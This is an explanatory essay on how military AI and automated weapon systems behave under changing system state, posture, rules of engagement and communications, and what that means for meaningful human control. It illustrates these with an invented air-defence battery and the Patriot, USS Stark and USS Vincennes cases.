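# How military AI systems behave differently under different conditions, and what that means for human control

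## System state, posture, rules of engagement and communications: what each term means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, steer vehicles and, in some weapons, find and attack targets. Governments, militaries and campaigners have argued for years about how people should keep control of such systems, and they have not agreed on a definition of control. Part of the difficulty is that a military system's behaviour is seldom fixed. It depends on the condition of the machine, its force's readiness for combat, the orders in effect, and whether anyone can still communicate with it.

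In this invented example, an air-defence unit, called a battery, has a radar, missile launchers and software that tracks and labels aircraft. On Monday the country is at peace. The radar works, the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, and a data link connects the battery to headquarters. The radar detects an aircraft that is sending no identification signal. The software labels it "unknown" and waits. Headquarters telephones the civil aviation authority and learns that the aircraft is a charter flight with a broken transponder.

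On Friday the software's code is the same as on Monday, but the country is at war and shrapnel has damaged part of the radar. Headquarters has authorised fire at anything the crew cannot positively identify as friendly, and enemy jamming has since cut the link. The crew has switched the software to its wartime setting, which makes it fire automatically when the link is down unless someone presses a stop button within fifteen seconds. A similar charter flight appears on the same course. The damaged radar returns a coarser signal, the software labels the aircraft a probable cruise missile, and the battery launches fifteen seconds later.

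Four conditions differ between the two days: system state, posture, rules of engagement and communications.

### The four conditions

System state is the machine's own condition at a given moment: its mode, its faults, the quality of its sensor data, its software version, and its remaining power or ammunition. A mode is a setting that determines which actions the machine takes by itself and which need human input. The damaged radar and the switch to automatic fire are both part of the battery's system state, as an empty launcher would be.

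Posture is the level of readiness and willingness to fight that commanders have ordered for a force, from peacetime patrol to open combat. Air defenders divide it into several scales. In the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), a field manual on short-range air defence, a white warning means that an air attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. States of readiness run from 5, for crews at rest or doing maintenance, to 1, for crews who are fighting or expect to be at any moment. A third scale, the alert state, sets staffing, equipment configuration and radar emissions, so an order about posture can also change a machine's system state.

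Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that say when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. The U.S. Army sorts its air-defence rules under six heads, among them the right of self-defence, the criteria for identifying an aircraft, and the level of command that may authorise a shot. Another of the six is the weapons control status, an order that sets how sure a crew must be of a target before firing:

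- Weapons hold: the crew may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it to.
- Weapons tight: the crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile under the current ROE. This is the normal status.
- Weapons free: the crew may fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly, within the ROE and the law of armed conflict.

Moving from weapons tight to weapons free changes how a crew may treat unidentified aircraft. Under weapons free the crew may fire on them, whereas under weapons tight it may do so only if they attack. The change makes no difference to aircraft the crew has confidently identified as friend or enemy. Damaged sensors and broken transponders leave more aircraft unidentified, so the same weapons free order can expose many more aircraft to fire when equipment is failing. A commander declares the status for a particular area and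 time, so two neighbouring batteries may be operating under different statuses.

Degraded communications are links that are slow, intermittent, one-way, jammed or lost. The U.S. Army's wider manual on air and missile defence, *FM 3-01* (2020), tells units to prepare primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and to follow set procedures during an outage. If every link fails, a fire unit switches to what the Army calls autonomous operations, in which the crew makes its own decisions under the last ROE it received. "Autonomous" here means that soldiers are cut off from their headquarters, not that a machine is choosing targets.

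The conditions also affect one another. A crew that loses communications keeps working under the last rules it received. If headquarters had gone back to weapons tight an hour after the jamming began on Friday, the crew would still have been working under weapons free. Posture can also change who makes decisions. As an air battle intensifies, the U.S. Army allows commanders to delegate the authority to engage down to the leader of a single Avenger team, a small crew with a vehicle-mounted missile launcher.

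A configuration is a particular combination of system state, posture, rules of engagement, communications and environment, and a transition is a change from one configuration to another while the system is in use. Even a few possible values for each condition produce many configurations.

### Weapons, decision-support tools and autonomous weapon systems

A weapon applies force, and many weapons contain no AI. A decision-support tool produces information or advice and leaves the action to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. One of its examples of decision support is MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that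 combines data from satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and social media. Trained models pick out vehicles and other objects in the data, and Palantir claims that the platform can alert users when conditions they have defined are met.

Decision support can still end in the use of force. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO give the example of software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile. Someone further down the chain may fire because of the label. The researchers also doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between a machine that carries out a human decision and a machine that makes one. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship works from a looser description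 of its target. An unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has looser orders still. The researchers focus instead on how much freedom the machine has in interpreting the command.

Conditions can move a system along that range during use. Wood and colleagues describe weapons with AI for "last mile targeting", which can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator. Such a weapon is close to a remote-controlled one while the link works, but becomes more autonomous if the link is jammed in mid-flight. The invented battery moves further along the range. On Monday its software is a decision-support tool attached to a weapon, but by Friday, after the switch to automatic fire, the whole battery is an autonomous weapon system. Classifying systems by type will miss these changes. Wood and colleagues accept this limit. They leave context out for reasons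 of length, and hold that whether a use is permissible rarely depends on the system alone.

### How conditions change what the machine does

Conditions alter behaviour by three routes: written mode logic, settings that people enter, and a trained model's response to changed inputs.

Written mode logic is code that engineers prepare in advance, such as "if the link is down and the wartime setting is on, fire unless someone objects". Goalkeeper, a naval gun system made by Thales to shoot down incoming missiles, has a mode in which it fires by itself. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use that mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify. Engineers define what the mode does, and crews and their superiors decide when to switch it on. Pre-programmed systems typically give the same output for the same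 input, which makes them easier for operators to control.

Settings are values that people enter before or during an operation. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, lists limits on time, area and permitted behaviour, pre-programmed responses to specific situations, and criteria for aborting. (Both work at the UK defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but they present the paper as research, not ministry policy.) If a commander widens the permitted area by ten kilometres, the code stays the same, but the machine will act in places where it previously did nothing. The weapons control status becomes a setting once someone enters it into the software.

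A trained model is software that learned its task from examples, so nobody wrote the rule it uses to tell a missile from an airliner. If the data it receives in use differ from its training data, which is called distribution shift, its outputs can change in ways no engineer intended or commander ordered. This is how Friday's "probable cruise missile" came about. People have some influence over the model beforehand because they choose its training examples. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider systems that adapt to their surroundings during use even less predictable.

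The three routes need different checks. An engineer can read mode logic and an officer can inspect settings, but people have to measure how a trained model responds to a damaged radar. On Friday all three contributed to a single launch, so an investigator who looked only at the code, or only at the orders, would find nothing wrong.

### Control during the action and control before it

Much writing on military AI describes the operator's role in terms of a control loop. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the machine is running.

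Boardman and McNeish warn that the picture is too simple. In the battery example, the crew is on the loop on Friday while headquarters is out of it, so the answer depends on which human is meant. They also warn that real-time supervision may be impossible or unwise. An adversary or the weather may block communications, an incoming missile may leave no time, and one person may have too many machines to watch or more information than anyone could take in. People may then have to rely on prior control, meaning the limits and instructions they give before the system acts. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, similarly distinguish ex-ante from real-time control. They also distinguish control from oversight, which they believe academic and policy writers often confuse.

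In an example from van Diggelen and colleagues, a surveillance drone is searching an area at low altitude when civilians come into view. Under real-time control, the operator sees them and chooses between a thorough search and the civilians' privacy. Under prior control, the operator has ruled out low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone follows that rule. Real-time control lets the operator respond to what is actually happening but may leave little time for thought, while prior control allows time for thought but requires the operator to guess what the drone will meet. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. That is sensible advice for a system with a working link, but without one the operator can't make late adjustments and has to rely entirely on decisions made in advance.

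The U.S. Army distinguishes positive control of airspace, in which an agency tracks and identifies aircraft electronically, from procedural control, which relies on orders everyone has agreed beforehand. An air defence fire unit that has lost its communications links works under procedural control. Unlike the unit's soldiers, software following a stored instruction may have no way to detect that the instruction no longer fits the situation.

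### What counts as human control

A NATO research task group, HFM-330, adopted a working description of human control, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. Under this description, people are in control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence what an AI-based system does, and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want, now or later. An earlier NATO team had divided control into six dimensions, which apply to the invented battery as follows.

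| Dimension | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice: the range of actions open to the person | The crew can track, warn, wait or ask for permission to fire | The crew can stop the launch or let it happen |
| Ability to influence the system, in real time or through limits beforehand | The software does nothing until someone approves | The crew has a stop button, and headquarters has no means of intervening |
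| Time to understand, decide and act | Several minutes | Fifteen seconds |
| Understanding of the situation | A telephone call identifies the charter flight | The crew sees only its own radar picture |
| Understanding of the system, including the quality of its information | The crew knows that "unknown" means no identification signal | Nothing on the screen links the missile label to the damaged radar |
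| Ability to predict what the system will do | The crew has drilled with this mode many times | Nobody has ever run automatic fire with a damaged radar |

The NATO team meant the dimensions as matters of degree. That fits the facts better than a yes-or-no judgment, but it leaves open how much is enough. HFM-330 drafted sample engineering requirements from the six dimensions, and each project must define for itself what terms like "sufficient time" and "sufficiently accurate" understanding mean. One requirement, which deals directly with prior control, is that the system must give people the information they need to understand the likely future situation in which it will act without their supervision.

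Low scores on several dimensions at once produce what diplomats at the United Nations call nominal human control. A person is present, perhaps because policy requires it, but lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome, and may be blamed for a fault in the design. Meaningful human control, by contrast, requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system to answer for its use of force. Governments disagree about what the phrase requires in law and policy. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, a NATO research report released in January 2026 treats meaningful human control as a property of people, machines and organisations together rather than a single feature, and offers 17 possible ways to secure it.

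The battery was under meaningful human control on Monday and at best nominal control on Friday, although the crew, launchers and software were the same. Control that is adequate in one configuration may be absent in another, and switching between the two can take less time than any formal review. Boardman and McNeish list rapidly reassessing human control during an operation as one of the problems that still need work. They expect it to be difficult but consider it necessary if people are to stay in control throughout.

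## Listing the conditions and counting the behaviours they produce

People can reassess human control during an operation only if they know which conditions may have changed. Designers and planners therefore need a list of these conditions long before the system is used.

Specification writers already do part of this work. *DI-IPSC-81431A*, a U.S. template for military system specifications, requires them to identify and define every state or mode that has its own requirements. Its examples include idle, training, degraded, backup, wartime and peacetime. *Function and Performance Specification (FPS)*, a similar template from Australia's Defence Materiel Organisation, adds "battle-short", a setting that keeps equipment running in combat when its protective cut-outs would normally stop it.

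Both lists mix the machine's condition with the force's posture. That is awkward for a battery that is degraded and at war at the same time, as the invented air-defence battery was on Friday. The U.S. template lets writers use any scheme they find useful, however, so a designer can give each condition a row of its own. A table for the invented battery might look like this:

| Condition | Possible values | Who or what can change it | How fast | Who learns of the change |
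|---|---|---|---|---|
| System state (6) | Intact, manual fire; intact, automatic fire; radar damaged, manual fire; radar damaged, automatic fire; restarting; out of missiles | Crew, enemy fire, wear, software updates | Instantly for damage, seconds for a mode, hours for a repair | The crew, if the fault detector works; headquarters, if the crew can report |
| Posture (4) | Peacetime patrol; raised alert; limited fighting; open combat | Senior commanders | Usually hours or days | Everyone the order reaches |
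| Weapons control status (3) | Hold; tight; free | The air-defence commander | The time it takes to send a message | Crews that receive the message |
| Communications (5) | Normal; slow; intermittent; receive-only; lost | Enemy jamming, weather, terrain, faults | Seconds | Sometimes only one end of the link |
| Environment (8) | Day or night, in clear or bad weather, with or without civil aircraft | Time, weather, airlines | Minutes to hours | People on the spot, though a crew may not hear of a new airline route |

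The last column matters most for human control. A crew knows which mode it has chosen but may not know about damage that the fault detector missed. When the link fails, headquarters also stops hearing about changes in the other rows. Posture affects how many people are watching. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. military specification, describes two wartime watch conditions for warships. In condition I, when combat is imminent, the entire battle crew is at its stations, while in condition III about a third of the crew is.

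Some changes, such as distribution shift, are not obviously anyone's doing. According to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a system that tested well can fail six months into use. The crew may see no fault light when it does.

### Configurations and transitions

Multiplying the number of values in each row gives the number of configurations:

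6 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 8 = 2,880

From any one of its 2,880 configurations, the battery can move to 5 other system states, 3 other postures, 2 other statuses, 4 other communication states or 7 other environments. That gives 21 single-condition transitions from each configuration and 2,880 × 21 = 60,480 in total. Each direction is counted separately because going from weapons tight to weapons free carries different risks from going back.

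These numbers are illustrative, and a real battery would have other rows and values, but the count would still grow quickly. Adding a condition with only two values, such as an old and a new software version, would double the configurations to 5,760 and raise the transitions to 126,720. A handbook from the FAA, the U.S. civil aviation regulator, includes both parts of this exercise, with engineers identifying a system's major modes and then defining how it moves between them.

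The raw count overstates the problem in some ways. In 480 of the configurations, a sixth of the total, the battery is out of missiles and can't fire, so they are all equivalent for an aircraft overhead. The 480 in which the software is restarting are also equivalent if the battery can't fire during a restart. Treating each group as a single case leaves 1,922. If the radar works equally well by day and by night, the designer can merge those values too, which leaves 962. But someone has to check that merging them is safe, because a tired crew at four in the morning may react more slowly to a fifteen-second warning.

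In other ways the count is too low, because it ignores the sequence of events. Four conditions changed between Monday and Friday, and four changes can happen in 24 sequences. An order to return to weapons tight takes effect if it reaches the crew a minute before jamming cuts the link. If headquarters sends it a minute after the link is cut, the crew does not receive it, and the crew and headquarters would pick different entries in the table.

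The table also reduces continuous quantities to a few values. "Radar damaged" covers everything from a slightly coarser signal to near blindness, and a slow link may delay a message by one second or by sixty. Some settings are continuous too. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes naval close-in guns such as Phalanx, which fire at anything that fits a preset profile. Operators set the profile's upper and lower limits for characteristics such as speed and angle of approach. The guns will also destroy friendly targets that fit the profile, so a small change to one limit can make a friendly aircraft a target. Designers have to divide such scales into bands, and they may not know where behaviour changes until they measure it.

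Planners also cannot safely drop a configuration just because it is rare, since an enemy looks for the bad combinations that weather produces only by chance. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* warns that data in operations may be sparse, degraded or deliberately adversarial.

### Two harmless changes that are dangerous together

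On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a U.S. Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track and intercept an incoming Scud ballistic missile. The fault was in conventional software, not AI, but it is an unusually clear example of two conditions interacting.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software lost a little precision when it converted the count into a 24-bit number. The software used this time to place the "range gate", the region where the radar should look for the target next. According to *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, the resulting error was proportional to both the target's velocity and the time the system had been running.

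Israeli data had shown a loss of accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. According to notes on the case from the University of North Carolina, those data implied that the system would fail to track a Scud after 20 hours. By the same proportion, the gate would take 200 hours to shift as far for a target moving at a tenth of a Scud's speed. So a battery that had run for 100 hours could still have tracked slow aircraft, and a freshly restarted one could have tracked a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

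GAO found that nobody had used Patriot against Scuds before or expected it to run continuously for long periods. The project office received the Israeli data on 11 February and the Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the failure. In the meantime the office sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the gate. In an online post about the report, Hefley points to a passage stating that Army officials assumed at the time that users never ran the system for more than eight hours at a stretch. The office understood the error but was wrong about how long crews were running the system, which the crews themselves knew.

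A table of conditions for Patriot would have needed a row for hours since restart, with a note of who knew that number. Even then, a designer who varied one condition at a time from a normal starting point could have missed the failure. Checking for interactions between conditions means changing them in pairs, which is far more work. For each configuration of the invented battery, 21 others differ in one condition and 169 differ in two.

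### Making the space smaller

Nobody could run a live trial of every transition, so designers try to reduce the number that can occur. One method is to forbid some combinations. A NASA architecture for space vehicles, for example, requires engineers to constrain the transitions between a vehicle's modes. For the battery, a designer might forbid automatic fire when the radar is damaged and allow "weapons free" status only in open combat. These two rules cut the 962 cases left after merging to 542.

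The rule about the radar would have prevented Friday's launch, provided the software detected the damage. If the fault detector missed it, the battery would enter the forbidden combination anyway. The rule would also slow a battery under heavy attack, which is the one most likely to have a damaged radar. Its crew would have to approve each shot by hand, perhaps too slowly to stop a salvo of missiles. Limiting weapons free to open combat would delay crews in a surprise attack, because they would have to wait for a change of posture as well as status. They could still defend themselves in the meantime, so the added risk would fall mainly on whoever the battery was protecting.

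Designers can also offer fewer modes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a directive on dependable AI, requires analysis of AI behaviour and the division of tasks between people and AI across all modes and levels of autonomy. Every extra mode therefore adds to the analysis. Ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, but limiting the crew to four prepared packages of settings reduces these to four.

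Aegis, the combat system on many U.S. warships, uses packages of this kind. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission before each deployment. The board prepares a set of behaviour packages covering semi-automatic and fully automatic operation, and the captain can activate them. But if the ship meets a situation that falls between two packages, the captain must choose one that is too permissive or one that is too restrictive. Feldman and his co-authors argue that AI in weapons will need to adapt because designers can't foresee every context. That may be right, but adaptation brings back the unpredictability that packages were meant to reduce.

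To declare an operating envelope, designers state the conditions in which tests have shown that the system works, and treat everything else as out of bounds. Engineers call this envelope the operational design domain. The UK Ministry of Defence requires developers to test an AI system throughout its envelope, including at the edges, and to show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside the envelope. Once the system is in service, users must monitor the surroundings to check that it is still within the envelope.

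Civil aviation is developing more precise ways to define such envelopes. Torens and Gupta (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, discuss AI that helps with landing and give daytime operation between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. as an example of a limit. They list two tasks as mandatory: monitoring the environment during flight and checking that conditions match the training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the same organisation, introduces a tabular language for recording the conditions, because developers have had little guidance on how to define them.

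An operating envelope drawn up for civilian use will seldom suit a war. When the UK buys a civilian robot for defence, the ministry's directive requires staff to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the robot was built for and those it will meet, and to test for any loss of performance. Schraagen argues that drones tested with AI in peacetime are not robust enough for wartime, because AI depends on plentiful data and stable judgments that war destroys. His argument rests largely on an analogy with self-driving cars rather than on drone trials, so it supports testing in harsh conditions but does not show how any particular weapon will perform. If he is right, the envelope will cover the fewest real situations in wartime, when the force most needs the system.

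An envelope also needs a safe exit, an action the system can take at the edge that keeps the danger to people acceptable. The University of York, in guidance on human control of AI, calls this a minimal risk state and shows how much it varies. A car can slow down and pull over. A ship may have to keep operating for several days to reach port, or stay where it is until a rescue mission arrives. An air-defence battery has no option as safe as pulling over, because ceasing fire protects the charter flight but exposes the town behind the battery if the next contact really is a missile.

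If the envelope requires a working link, an enemy can also force the battery out of it by jamming the link. Designers could extend the envelope to cover a lost link, but they would then have to show that the battery behaves acceptably without one. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and it makes a designated senior officer responsible for identifying and managing those risks. It does not say how much effectiveness to give up for a safer envelope.

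All of this depends on someone noticing that the system has left its envelope. The ministry requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate", but CSIS says this requirement has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. A monitor that relies on the damaged radar may also show conditions as normal.

### Groups of systems with different pictures and orders

Suppose a second battery joins the first. If the two share an environment, posture and weapons control status, and only their system states and communications vary separately, the pair has 4 × 3 × 8 × 30 × 30 = 86,400 configurations. If their postures and statuses can also differ, the total is 8 × 360 × 360 = 1,036,800, twelve times as many. Crews can plan around deliberate differences in status, but a broken link can create a difference that nobody knows about.

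Say both batteries are at weapons free when jamming cuts the second one off. Headquarters then orders weapons tight because friendly aircraft are returning through the area, but only the first battery receives the order. An aircraft appears that neither crew can identify. The first crew holds its fire, while the second is still permitted to shoot. Both crews are following the latest orders they have, and each may have a clear screen, a stop button and plenty of time. Only someone who could see both batteries at once would notice the failure, and nobody can do that while the link is down.

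The batteries' radars may also show different things. An intact radar might show two slow aircraft where a damaged one shows a single fast contact. If the software normally divides targets between the batteries, each may leave a contact to the other after the link breaks, or both may fire at it. The fallback behaviours that govern what each battery does alone may be sensible separately but still produce a bad result together.

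Boardman and McNeish warn more generally that people may keep control of each system and still lose control of the group, because interactions among machines and people produce behaviour nobody anticipated. They recommend a new assessment whenever someone connects systems, followed by monitoring for unwanted behaviour, but they leave the problem itself for further research. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires developers to consider failures that spread from one system to another. For a group like the two batteries, a planner could at least add a row to the table for the last order each member received and the time it arrived.

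Restoring the link is also a transition. The software must merge two pictures, and one aircraft may appear as two tracks, labelled friendly by the first battery and hostile by the second. Designers have to decide beforehand how the software will choose between the labels. If it keeps the newer one, a reading from the damaged radar can overwrite a correct identification. Waiting for a person to choose avoids that error but takes time the crews may not have.

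## Turning rules of engagement and posture into machine settings

A battery receives its weapons control status as two words, but its software can act only on values that somebody enters. Several people work between a government's decision and the battery's console, and each has to make the language more exact.

### From a minister's decision to a console

In *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, Vestner (2021) traces military instructions from strategy through doctrine, plans and rules of engagement (ROE) down to orders. Military legal advisers usually draft the ROE, which combine political and military requirements within the limits of the law. Lower ranks often receive only a simplified version on a card. A console setting simplifies the rules further, and the software applies it as set, without the option a soldier has of asking an officer when the card is unclear.

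Suppose the government in the invented example wants the battery to protect a port without endangering civil flights. The order might change as follows on its way down:

| Step | Who decides | What they decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political guidance | Ministers | Protect the port and keep civil aviation safe | How much risk to the port is acceptable to spare an airliner |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders, with legal advisers | Fire on aircraft that attack or show hostile intent | Which behaviour shows hostile intent |
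| Weapons control status | The air-defence commander | Weapons tight in the port sector until 6 p.m. | How good an identification has to be |
| Console setting | The crew | A zone on the map, a minimum speed, a list of identification codes, manual fire | Anything the crew did not think to enter |

Senior leaders' views can affect machine settings without anyone rewriting the rules in between. According to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has expressed disdain for "stupid rules of engagement" meant to reduce civilian harm. An officer who hears that may read an ambiguous rule more loosely and change a setting, and the console would show the new number but not the reason for it.

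Some parts of an order translate well into machine settings. Vestner lists geographical zones, authorised tasks, time checks and advance permission to engage or spare particular targets. A designer can add speed, altitude and identification codes, because sensors can measure them and software can compare the readings with stored values. Rules of engagement can also require a system to alert a person to unexpected events.

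Hostile intent is harder to encode because it concerns what somebody is about to do. Designers can list signs of it, such as a direct approach or radio silence, but an innocent pilot may show all of them. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. An officer can cap the size of a warhead, but the advantage of destroying a bridge depends on the plan and may disappear within hours. Surrender also depends on context, because a model might learn to recognise raised hands, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them.

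Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, hold that only human reasoning can assess proportionality and the risk of collateral harm. They limit this claim to present systems by adding "(not yet)" when they discuss algorithms. For now, a crew that wants automatic fire has to enter criteria in place of that judgment, such as "inside the zone, above this speed, with no friendly code". These criteria will cover some aircraft the order was meant to spare and miss some it was meant to stop.

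### How Aegis stores a captain's decisions

The Aegis combat system lets a warship's captain make many of these choices before a fight. The behaviour packages that officers and senior crew prepare before a deployment rest on conditional rules, which Aegis crews call doctrine. (The word has nothing to do here with the general military doctrine that Vestner discusses.)

Suppose a rule tells the system to prepare a missile and ask an operator to approve the shot if a contact is in a certain sector, is approaching faster than a certain speed and gives no friendly code. If the captain changes the action to "fire unless an operator stops it", the degree of automation rises but the description of the target stays the same. The target description and the degree of automation need separate thought. A captain might accept automatic fire against something that flies just above the waves at missile speed,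 but still want a person to approve every shot at an aircraft.

Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy defense secretary, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021) that Aegis and the Army's Patriot have automatic modes because a large raid would overwhelm human operators. Crews can quickly return either system to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area.

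Work argues that a weapon may complete a lawful attack without further supervision once a person has decided to start it, as long as it stays inside authorised limits of space and time. He considers a general requirement for real-time supervision unrealistic. If he is right, most of the human judgment has to go into writing the rule's conditions, which the captain must do before knowing which aircraft will meet them.

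### USS Stark, 1987: permission to fire and a gun on stand-by

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The Stark did not have Aegis, and its crew used none of the defenses it did have: a Phalanx close-in gun, missiles, a larger gun and launchers for chaff, which decoys incoming missiles.

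The rules did not require the ship to wait. According to the official investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many redactions, the ROE gave a commander both the right and the responsibility to protect his unit. They also contained the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The staff who briefed the ship had called a deliberate attack on a U.S. warship unlikely, but an indiscriminate one a significant danger.

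The investigators reconstructed the evening almost minute by minute:

- At about 8:50 p.m. the sailor who operated the Phalanx and a fire-control radar left for the toilet. A senior technician had agreed, but the absent sailor had not told the tactical action officer, who was running the operations room.
- At 9:03 the fighter was 43 nautical miles away. A petty officer asked to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait.
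- At 9:05 the fighter turned towards the ship from about 32 miles. Nobody in the operations room noticed.
- At 9:07 it launched the first missile. The tactical action officer now saw the turn, sent for the captain and ordered another officer to the weapons control console, where the ship's second-in-command was occupying the seat.
- At 9:08 the fighter launched the second missile, and the Stark sent its first radio warning, in wording that did not match the ROE.
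- At 9:09 the first missile hit. The second followed 20 to 30 seconds later.

The Phalanx was on stand-by throughout, and a sailor armed the chaff launchers only in the last minute or so. The captain thought he had set "condition III yellow", but the tactical action officer and two others on watch thought it was "condition III white". If the Navy's colours meant the same as the Army's air-defence warnings, the crew was working to two different postures, and the Phalanx's stand-by setting suited only white, the more relaxed one.

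The sensors worked much better than the settings. The crew tracked the aircraft continuously from 9:01 and knew that it was an Iraqi F-1, but the tactical action officer wrongly assumed that its pilot would fly past, as others had.

Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". The Phalanx gun may not have worked reliably, however. A badly connected wire had been making it fail one of its tests intermittently, although the captain had heard that it would work in battle-short mode. The crew had not fired it in training since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they needed an approved gunnery area. Switching the gun to automatic would have given the ship a better chance, but how much better is uncertain.

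### USS Vincennes, 1988: a hostile label and a climbing airliner

The Navy changed its posture before its rules. Four days after the attack, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) quoted Admiral Bernsen saying his ships were on heightened alert under unchanged ROE. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the later revision of the rules in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The revised rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent, and commanders were told they did not have to be shot at before responding. The Stark's rules already contained something close to that, so the revision seems to have loosened the rules as much by emphasis as by new permission.

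On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The Airbus flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected it. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed all 290 people on board.

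Aegis recorded its own data, so the investigators could compare the tapes with what the crew remembered:

| Question | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Was it climbing or descending? | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending quickly towards the ship |
| What code was it sending? | The ship's main radar system held only a Mode III code, which fits a civil aircraft but does not prove one | A Mode II code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
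| What type was it? | Nothing, since Aegis could not identify aircraft types | An F-14 |
| Where was it? | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from the centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The Mode II reading did appear once, on a separate console. The operator had aimed that console's range gate, the area from which it collects replies, at Bandar Abbas, and the gate stayed there unless someone moved it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day may have carried the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The investigators could not confirm this, but if it happened, the gate was still set to Bandar Abbas after the aircraft it was meant for had flown on.

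The false report that the aircraft was descending is stranger, because the sailor who made it had a screen that showed the aircraft climbing. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress rejects information that conflicts with what he already expects. The officer who coordinated air defence passed the report to the captain without looking at his own screen, which also showed a climb. The captain was using a large display to follow the gunboats, and he could not have seen the error there because it did not show altitude in real time.

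Two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack.

Crowe also noted that the crew had classed the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mistook it for an F-14. If nobody had ever mentioned an F-14, he wrote, that label would have remained and the captain would have had to treat the aircraft in the same way. On the invented battery's Monday, "unknown" meant that the crew should wait, but the default label on the Vincennes applied the wartime posture to each new track before anyone had learned anything about it.

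However, the posture did not make the shootdown inevitable. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a secondary account, the nearby USS Sides judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

The Vincennes already had the correct altitude for Flight 655. Better automation for combining data might still have prevented the disaster, as some work suggests, but a display that showed the captain the aircraft was climbing would have been a smaller and more certain improvement, and Crowe recommended looking into one. Fully automatic fire could easily have produced the same result, because a rule for firing on unidentified aircraft that approach from a military airfield and don't answer the radio would have included Flight 655.

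### Failing to fire and firing wrongly

The Stark failed to fire on an attacker and the Vincennes fired on an airliner. A little arithmetic shows how posture shifts the balance between these errors. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *M* the harm from missing an attacker, and *W* the harm from wrongly firing on an innocent aircraft. Firing causes less expected harm than waiting when

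p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M).

If missing an attacker is as bad as mistaking a harmless contact for one, the threshold for treating a contact as hostile is a 50 per cent probability that it is. If a commander treats a missed attacker as four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. An order that stresses protecting the ship lowers the threshold in the same way, even if it contains no numbers.

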